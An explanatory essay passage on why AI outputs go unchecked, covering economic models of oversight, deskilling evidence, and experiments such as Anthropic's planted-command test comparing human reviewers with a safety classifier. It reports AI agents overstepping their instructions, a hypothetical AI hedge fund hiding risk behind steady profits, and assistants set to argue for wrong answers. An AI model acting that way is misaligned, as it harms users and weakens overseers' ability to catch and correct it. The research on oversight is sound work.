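Unchecked work does harm only when it is wrong, so the model multiplies the amount of unchecked AI work by the degree to which the AI departs from what people wanted. If that departure is 10%, the equivalent of two tasks goes wrong unnoticed at first and 3.5 later. Catalini and colleagues also assume that AI systems drift further from people's intentions as the gap widens, unless people spend more time steering them. This drift would make the harm grow faster, but they don't estimate its rate.

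The paper doesn't estimate anything else in the model from data either. Wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power are all assumptions, so the model can show how a gap might widen but not how wide it is today. More computing power can only widen the gap in this model, because it appears in the formula for automating but not in the one for checking. MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time a person needs to check work as "fixed by biology". But the paper's own formula allows that time to fall if better tools reveal errors sooner, and software can already check some work, such as formal proofs. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. They assume that this penalty is large but don't measure it.

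The formula for checking probably exaggerates how much slow feedback hinders checking. An engineer can check a bridge's load calculations in a few days without waiting fifty years to see whether it stands. Slow feedback should also make a task harder to automate, since developers have less to train an AI on. The paper advises workers to look for jobs with slow feedback for this reason. The runaway risk zone would then be smaller than the model implies, and would consist mainly of work that looks finished long before anyone can tell whether it is good, such as a corporate strategy that raises this quarter's figures.

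### One firm's saving, other people's loss

Suppose a company sells rent software to housing associations and uses AI agents to write each update. A thorough check of an update costs £50,000. One update in ten contains a fault that would cost landlords and tenants £2 million, and the check would catch it, so each check prevents an average loss of £200,000. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, through refunds and lost contracts, the check saves it an average of £20,000. The company is better off skipping the check unless it has to bear at least a quarter of the damage.

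Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this one a "Trojan Horse" because the faulty work looks like good work. It passes its tests and earns revenue before the damage appears. They imagine an AI-run hedge fund that reports steady profits while taking on a risk that will eventually ruin it. An economy full of such work, which they call a "Hollow Economy", would report high output but produce little of real value.

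In the model, a firm's best checking budget rises with the share of the harm it has to pay for and the number of agents it uses, and falls as the AI becomes better aligned with what people want. A firm also has a reason to check too little because it pays for the whole investigation when it looks into a failure, even though the findings would help every other firm using the same AI.

The problem is smaller where a firm suffers from its own mistakes. A firm that pays a fraudster loses its own money, so it has a reason to check without being forced to. Cases in the runaway risk zone should therefore be most common where the victims are strangers to the firm or can't tell who harmed them.

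### Who will be able to check?

Catalini and colleagues think AI could also reduce the number of people who are any good at checking. They call the first way the "missing junior loop". Trainees learn to judge work by doing a lot of it, and the routine work they learn on is often the easiest to automate. In the simplest version of the model, experience grows with hands-on work and deliberate practice and fades at a constant rate, so in the long run

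experience = (hands-on work + practice) ÷ rate of fading

Suppose trainee solicitors spend eight hours a week drafting contracts and two on practice exercises. If AI takes over six of those drafting hours, their total practice drops from ten hours to four, and the next generation gets 40% as much experience. By the formula for checking, each check then costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. A firm that stopped training may not suffer for years, and when it does, it can try to hire solicitors trained elsewhere.

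This equation leaves out the hours people spend checking. If trainees learn from reviewing AI drafts, and especially from being told what they missed, they will lose less experience than it predicts. Catalini and colleagues also suggest that experts' wages may rise faster than their skill, making the best checkers too expensive to use. If a solicitor with twice the experience costs three times as much, each of her checks costs 50% more. But by the same arithmetic, a less experienced workforce would check more cheaply, which contradicts the missing junior loop. The paper avoids this contradiction by holding wages fixed when it models the loss of experience.

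The second way is the "codifier's curse". When a senior solicitor corrects an AI-drafted lease and notes her reasons, she creates an example the next AI can learn from. She is paid for the correction now, but it may reduce the need for her later. Solicitors might do better if they all refused such work, but each knows that someone else would take the money.

In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says the curse extends well beyond software, to legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage. The paper does not measure how much expertise records of corrections capture. Past corrections are most useful for cases that recur, so a solicitor whose clients keep bringing new problems has less to fear than one who reviews standard leases. The curse also has a benefit, because an AI that learns from an expert's corrections should make fewer of those mistakes,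 leaving fewer for the missing juniors to catch.

### Evidence on lost skill

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill when they use AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it.

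Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4%, or 145 of 648 patients. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Besides chance, a change in the patients or the season could have produced the same fall, and no group of doctors went without AI throughout for comparison. Once the AI software arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it (American College of Gastroenterology, 2025). This helps make the later patients with and without AI comparable, but it doesn't make the earlier patients comparable to the later ones. Healthcare in Europe reports that the researchers acknowledged that other factors might be responsible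 and that less experienced doctors might respond differently.

Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* gives the detection rate in the later examinations that did use AI as 25.3%, below the 28.4% the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. The cause is unclear. The software may have made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also raised the possibility that earlier trials overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it.

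If the fall was real, its speed is surprising. Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight it. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, and it differs somewhat from the gradual loss of experience that Catalini and colleagues describe.

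The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. Endoscopists elsewhere have maintained their detection rates with no sign of lost skill, though that evidence is observational too. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a paper on a Norwegian trial, notes that recent studies of everyday practice have also cast doubt on whether the software helps doctors find more. If it doesn't, a hospital's doctors could lose unaided skill without finding more when they use the software.

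Evidence about trainees is more relevant to the missing junior loop, and it points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained conventionally, once they were working independently. The AI-trained doctors did better on measures of quality. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result. These trainees also still performed the examinations themselves, with software pointing things out, whereas a junior solicitor whose firm no longer gives her contracts to draft loses that practice.

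None of these colonoscopy studies establishes that AI changed doctors' skill. To test this, researchers could randomly assign the software to some centres, wait six months, and then have every doctor work without it.

#### Fewer juniors

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), cited by Catalini and colleagues, found that US employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations stayed stable. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace work, and young people's employment held steady or grew where AI is mostly used to assist it. The investment firm SignalFire found that large technology companies hired 25% fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023.

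We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing juniors, and the contrast between the two kinds of use makes that explanation more plausible. But the evidence is observational, and many of the exposed jobs are in technology, where firms had other reasons to cut back after their hiring boom during the pandemic.

Catalini and colleagues treat the 16% as direct evidence of the missing junior loop, but it supports only the first half of their claim, by suggesting that fewer young people are getting the jobs in which their predecessors learned. Whether the profession will check less well as a result depends on what the remaining juniors learn, and on whether those who missed out learn some other way. A 2019 study by Matthew Beane, which they also cite, found that robotic surgery left trainees with too little practice, but that some acquired the skills through unofficial "shadow learning".

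### When buyers can't tell careful work from cheap work

A firm that uses AI knows which of its work it has checked, but its customers usually don't. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can go wrong when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. A used-car buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", will offer only what the average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of good cars, so they take them off the market. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw their cars.

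The buyer of a lemon finds out when it breaks down, but there are some goods whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these *credence goods* in 1973. A driver can tell that her car runs after a repair, but not whether it needed the new part. Reputation protects buyers much less here, because a dishonest mechanic's customers may still be satisfied with the work.

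Acting on an AI output doesn't always reveal whether it was right. When a system enters the wrong amount for an invoice, the supplier may complain. But if a housing manager follows a recommendation to send a tenant a legal notice, she will never see what the tenant would have done with a repayment plan.

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, applies Akerlof's reasoning to work that AI can imitate. The model has two kinds of producer: those who have spent years learning to do the work well and those who haven't. Both may use AI. A buyer will try to tell their work apart only if

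*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*

where *g* is how reliably an inspection distinguishes the two, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), Δ*q* is the difference in value between careful and cheap work, and *c* is the cost of inspecting one item. If buyers stop inspecting, they pay everyone the average value:

price = *λ* × value of careful work + (1 − *λ*) × value of cheap work

Here *λ* is the share of the work on offer that is careful.

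#### How careful translators leave

In a market for translated equipment manuals, a careful translation might be worth £500 to the buyer. A cheap one, which a seller produces with AI for £10 and doesn't read, is worth £100 because some of its instructions are wrong. An inspection costs £120. While the AI's writing is still clumsy, *g* is 0.5 and an inspection is worth 0.5 × £400 = £200. Once the writing becomes fluent but no more accurate, *g* falls to 0.25. An inspection is then worth only £100, which is less than it costs, so buyers stop inspecting.

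At that point 60 of every 100 translations are careful. The careful translators fall into three groups of 20, with costs of £360, £280 and £200 per manual. Whenever a careful translator leaves, a cheap seller takes her place.

| Careful translations per 100 | Price | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | £340 | The 20 with costs of £360 |
| 40 | £260 | The 20 with costs of £280 |
| 20 | £180 | The 20 with costs of £200 |
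| 0 | £100 | Nobody careful is left |

Each of these translators' work was worth well over what it cost her to produce, and buyers would have paid her enough if they could have recognised it. The 100 translations were originally worth £16,800 more than they cost to make, but by the end they are worth only £9,000 more. This loss doesn't require the cheap sellers to lie, and it happens even though every buyer makes a sensible decision about inspection.

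The outcome depends on how bad the cheap work is. If a cheap translation were worth £300, the price with 60 careful ones would be £420 and nobody would leave. Cao argues that better AI puts more pressure on careful producers because their work becomes harder to distinguish. But in the model, better AI also raises the average value of the work, and therefore the price careful producers receive. It hurts them most when its work improves faster in appearance than in quality, or when sellers of cheap work flood the market. With cheap translations worth £300, the first group would begin to leave once more than 70% of the work was cheap.

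Buyers might then be right to leave. A translation worth £300 that costs £10 adds £290 of value, while one worth £500 that costs £360 adds £140. Cao accepts that cheap work can be an efficient replacement when people use it up, as they do with machine-woven cloth. Knowledge differs from cloth because people build on it. Later researchers rely on today's papers, and developers train new AI on them, so a mediocre paper that satisfies its buyer may still harm readers who had no part in the purchase.

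Cao finds that the conditions for this decline are further along in some fields than in others. Doctors still review AI-written hospital summaries because a mistake could injure a patient. Lawyers check AI-drafted filings because courts punish them for invented citations. Online platforms are at the other extreme, since they mostly reward whatever attracts attention. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated content, but says disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or earnings. This evidence shows where institutions have stopped distinguishing careful work from careless work, or never did, but Cao doesn't track whether careful producers leave.

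### Guarantees, liability and insurance

Careful sellers also have a reason to escape Akerlof's spiral. In the last row of the table, a translator who could prove her work was careful could charge £500 while everyone else gets £100. She doesn't need the buyer to inspect anything if she can make a promise that a careless seller couldn't afford.

Suppose 2% of careful translations contain a serious mistake, compared with 30% of cheap ones, and the careful translator promises to pay £2,000 for each mistake. The promise costs her £40 per manual on average, so even with costs of £360 she makes £100. A cheap seller who made the same promise would pay out £600 per manual on average and lose money. Buyers can therefore trust the promise without knowing anything about translation. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete in this way, selling guaranteed results instead of software. Demand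 for reliable work would then raise the pay of people who can check, much as good checkers became more valuable to their employers in Huang and colleagues' model.

But the guarantee works only if buyers discover the mistakes. If they discover one in five, a cheap seller who offers the same guarantee pays out an average of £120 per manual and still earns £370. To drive that seller out, the guarantee would have to be more than about £8,200, which a freelance translator may be unable to pay. For a true credence good, no guarantee is large enough, because buyers never discover the mistakes and so never claim.

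A guarantee also protects only the customer. Tenants have no contract with the company that wrote the rent software, so they need the law to make it pay for harming them. If the company in the earlier example had to pay for all the damage it caused, it would spend £50,000 on a check to avoid an average bill of £200,000, and courts would not have to tell it how to check. But if victims could trace only one fault in five to the company, its expected bill would fall to £40,000, and it would go back to skipping the check unless courts awarded more than the harm done in the cases that reached them.

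Liability also fails when a company can't pay. If the software company owns only £300,000, it can lose at most 15% of the £2 million, less than the 25% that would make it check. Catalini and colleagues therefore propose that companies using highly autonomous agents should have to hold insurance or set money aside in proportion to the harm they could do.

An insurer has its own reasons to find out how well a company checks. In February 2026, the paper reports, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured AI agent after it was tested with simulated attacks to see how it might fail. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company provided the certification that insurers relied on. An insurer that can see an agent's logs could charge less for careful use and refuse to cover the rest. It would then do some of the checking that customers can't, although it too is one of Shapiro's guardians,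 with an interest in selling policies.

The bigger difficulty is that AI failures may all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance in any year of a £1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If the losses instead come from one fault in a model that all the companies use, the insurer pays £1 billion in about one year in a hundred and nothing in the other years. The average is £10 million a year either way, but only a very large insurer could survive the second case. Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the widest harms from the most capable systems.

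They also expect liability and insurance to favour big firms, which can afford the reserves and the best experts. Customers who pay enough would get work that someone accepts liability for. Everyone else would get what the paper calls "best-effort automation", and the lemons problem would continue among those least able to bear its consequences.

### Paying for better checking

A company that keeps a record of how its AI fails has little reason to share it with competitors, so each company has to discover the same faults on its own. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund shared records of failures and outcomes, common formats for reporting incidents, and research into how AI systems reach their results. These measures would make checks cheaper for everyone, including small firms, and give insurers the loss data they need to set premiums.

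Asked in the Farsight interview where policymakers should start, Catalini lists retraining first, followed by open-source AI models, public records of this kind and better conditions for start-ups. He doesn't mention liability there, although he says earlier that the companies deploying AI should bear the cost of its risks. He also thinks detailed rules of the kind the European Union favours go out of date before they take effect. That objection applies less to liability, since a law that makes a company pay for harm needn't describe the technology that caused it.

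Catalini and colleagues recommend replacing lost junior work with simulated practice, in which trainees work through realistic cases with hidden errors and get immediate feedback. The firm in the solicitors' example would have to raise practice from two hours a week to eight to keep experience at its old level, and the trainees would earn it nothing during those hours. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly suggests that experienced staff regularly work without AI, as pilots have to fly without autopilot. A hospital could do this at little expense by switching the software off on certain days, and the detection rates on those days would also show whether its doctors were losing skill.

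The paper points out that simulation has a limit. If a simulator could reproduce every case that might arise in a job, developers could use it to train an AI to do the job. People will therefore still need experience of real and unusual cases to check the work that only they can check.

Shared records raise a similar problem. A library of AI mistakes, with experts' explanations of what was wrong, would help trainees learn to check, but it would also help developers build AI that avoids those mistakes. In the model, such records lower the cost of both automating and checking, so public money spent on them narrows the gap only if the cost of checking falls faster. Governments could make that more likely by first funding records of outcomes in work with slow feedback, such as which tenants caught up with their rent after a repayment plan, because checkers have the least to check against there.

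## How often do people check AI outputs, and how many errors do they catch?

The 80% catch rate for the clerk checking invoices was hypothetical. When researchers plant errors in AI outputs and count how many people notice, they often find much lower rates, below 14% in one large study. Psychologists had reason to expect this long before chatbots existed, because they had studied people whose job was to watch a machine that nearly always worked.

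### The job that automation leaves to people

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automatic systems such as those in chemical plants. She observed that designers think of operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't automate, and also have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person can't attend properly for more than about half an hour to something that hardly ever changes. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand also lose the skill they would need in an emergency.

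She also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to check its decisions. If the computer works faster than a person or uses more information than a person can take in, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The housing manager is in that position when, an hour before the letters go out, she reads recommendations drawn from years of ledgers.

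The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term *automation bias* in 1996 for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In 1999, they and Mark Burdick tested for it with a simulated flight task in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. Those participants monitored less well than people without the aid, and they missed events that it did not flag. They also followed the aid's advice when that advice contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be accurate.

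A related term, *complacency*, means watching a machine too little because it seems reliable. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people supervise an automatic system while doing two other tasks. Participants missed far more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

Neither term fits every skipped check, because skipping a check can be sensible when errors are rare and do little harm. The terms fit best when a check was worth making and the person had the evidence needed to make it.

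### Why people miss errors

People tend to miss rare errors. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they gave up sooner.

Habit is a separate problem, because a person who clicks "approve" out of habit isn't looking for errors. When many requests look alike and the answer is nearly always yes, people begin to respond to how a request looks without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

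Checking also competes with other work. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Few AI users are in that situation, since most use AI so they can get on with something else.

Chatbots give right and wrong answers in the same assured tone. This leaves readers without a warning sign, such as a clumsy sentence or an odd figure, that can prompt them to look more closely. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of experiments on chatbot errors, that readers' suspicion may therefore depend on something that makes a possible error visible, such as an inconsistency or a source they can open.

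Finally, people may leave the checking to each other. The housing manager may assume that the software company tested its product, while the company assumes that she reads each file. Adding a second reviewer may not help. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, the crews were as likely to miss problems the computer missed and to follow its wrong advice. In another experiment, people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to account for their own accuracy.

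### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer as it writes software. By default, it used to ask for permission before each command. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, an AI model called a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow or block each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

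Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

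Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. They might have done better if they had seen only a few difficult cases instead of a long run of routine ones.

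Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved the commands, because five out of six did so even early in a session.

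In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a larger piece of work, which suggests that they read plans more closely. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user probably has an opinion about it. Many of those rejections will be requests to do the work differently rather than responses to danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

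By June 2026, nearly half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had also written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts turned off.

#### How far to believe the 13.6%

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

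The testers also had little to lose. They weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. A developer whose company's customer records were at stake would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic reports that, among real-use sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used each mode for different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

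The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, but it would have been unusable. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the August experiment, but it had tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 real commands from its own staff's sessions. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. If ten commands in 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier with those error rates would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. Each false alarm does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. If all 48 went to a person instead, the person might soon go back to clicking "approve", because most of them would be harmless.

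The experiment compares a classifier with people who were mostly not reading, so it doesn't show how well a careful reviewer would do. The 13.6% is better evidence of what happens when a product asks people the same question dozens of times. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves, and in its earlier post it conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

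### Carelessness or better-placed attention?

Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had looked at how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.)

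Anthropic explains this as a change in method. A beginner who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. This could be a better use of time. Suppose two developers each spend ten minutes supervising 200 commands. One spends three seconds on each command. The other ignores 190 and spends a minute on each of the ten that touch shared data. The second developer would look careless to anyone counting approvals, but she will probably catch more of the serious errors, provided she can tell which ten commands matter.

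Other explanations are less flattering, and Anthropic mentions some of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the change may only reflect people adjusting the settings to suit them. People who disliked the tool may have given up long before their 750th session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical account of the same data, saying that experienced users grant the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

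Anthropic had its AI model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Some of the rest came from users who already had all the help they needed. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about three turns out of a hundred.

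Some of Anthropic's other data fits poorly with the idea that people save their attention for difficult work. Among companies that build their own agents on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. The agent partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

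An interruption can also come too late. A developer who watches the agent rewrite a file in the wrong style can stop it and undo the change, but a command that deletes a database may finish before she has read it. Even so, the rise in interruptions makes it unlikely that experienced users have stopped watching. Whether they catch more errors than beginners is still unknown, because nobody planted errors in the sessions Anthropic analysed in February. Planting dangerous commands in the work of both groups, as in the August experiment, would show which group catches more.

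### Following a chatbot's advice

Most people use AI for answers and advice, which don't require them to approve a command. Blanchard and colleagues point out that experiments on such advice usually record only whether people relied on a wrong answer. Someone who relied on one may never have doubted it, may have doubted it but not looked it up, or may have looked it up and missed the mistake.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot and did so on more than half of the problems. Shaw and Nave had secretly set it to give wrong answers to some problems.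 In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports an experiment with 359 people in which participants who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. The difficulty of checking doesn't explain much of why they accepted the wrong answers, since anyone can test an answer of 10 cents by adding it to $1.10. Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with minimal scrutiny. Some participants may instead have thought about the answer and failed to see the mistake.

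*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from how often an assistant has been right. In the first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice science and logic questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time with some students, twice with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

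On the fifth question, students whose assistant had always been right switched to its answer 95% of the time. Those whose assistant had always been wrong still switched 61% of the time, although they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Each student felt unsure about this question, so about 40% would have switched by chance. The assistant's arguments account for the rest, and they were about as persuasive when false as when true. Across all three groups, 51% of students had the right answer before the conversation and 47% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

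Feedback made a large difference. In the figures Jones and colleagues highlight from their four experiments, people who learned the correct answers followed a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. The earlier 61% is higher because people are easier to sway when they are unsure. Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to deceive their users, so these experiments don't show how often people come away from one with a false belief. But they suggest that people can't judge an assistant's accuracy from conversation alone. Users rarely learn within a minute whether an answer was right.

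Checking AI outputs doesn't always protect people from errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment on searching for information in which 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied on the chatbot too much. Some asked the same chatbot to confirm its own answers. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

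People can also make mistakes when they have good advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean, Payne and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. When tested alone, the AI models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used its usual resources. A model's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to how well people will do with it.

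### What people say about checking

People's own accounts are more reassuring. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, conducted for Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public information campaigns. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. About a quarter mentioned comparing the AI's answer with other sources. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, which won't catch errors that look plausible.

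Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Although 54% of respondents were wary of trusting AI, 66% used it regularly. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

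These results can both be true. Someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day and looks up one of the answers can truthfully say that she sometimes checks and that she relies on answers she hasn't evaluated. To work out how many errors get through, we would need to know what share of outputs people check, which neither figure measures.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a study of 153 frequent chatbot users, found no sign that people who trust chatbots less check their answers more. The correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them was 0.01, on a scale where −1 would mean that the most trusting people always check least. About 67% said they double-checked before acting, while only 37% said they generally trusted the answers. The sample was mostly students in technical subjects, and Pyae measured each attitude with a single question, so the study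 could have missed a weak link. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, which is still too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

### Why people rely on AI they distrust

Gillespie and colleagues found that people doubt AI's safety, security and effects on society more than its technical ability to give useful answers, which partly explains why they rely on it despite distrusting it. Someone may worry about what a chatbot does with her data, or what it will do to her profession, and still expect it to summarise a report correctly.

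Even people who doubt an AI's accuracy don't know which of its answers are wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message that AI is unreliable lowered people's general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of a specific false claim from an AI. The students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues behaved similarly. They knew their assistant was unreliable, but they didn't know the answer to the question, and the assistant gave them an argument.

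People learn from experience only about the errors they notice. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that Reddit users posting about generative AI from 2022 to 2025 expressed trust and distrust almost equally often, and most often gave their own experience as the reason. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked AI outputs at first and became more trusting after using AI for an extended period. The AI may have been reliable, or the respondent may have missed its mistakes.

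Checking AI outputs also takes just as much work for people who distrust them. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," another respondent wrote. Half the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, so some people probably use it at work without believing it is reliable.

### Changes that raised catch rates

General warnings are the most common remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who didn't. Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. Americans surveyed by Kelley and colleagues disliked such notices and preferred reminders to verify the results, but the survey doesn't show whether those reminders would lead anyone to check.

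In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, links to sources worked better. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or with explanations that contradicted themselves. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. An explanation may only make an answer feel complete, without giving readers a source to check it against.

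In three different tasks, users also became better at spotting an AI's errors when Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave them short descriptions of the kinds of case it got wrong. Similarly, the accounts department in the earlier example needed to check far fewer invoices once it knew that the errors were mostly in those with odd layouts.

Results are less clear for designs that slow people down. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three such designs on 400 people: a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. Some became more confident after a poor decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of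 making users reflect on an AI's plan and draft. Users generally judged work with planted errors less accurately than error-free work, as we would expect if they tended to approve what they saw.

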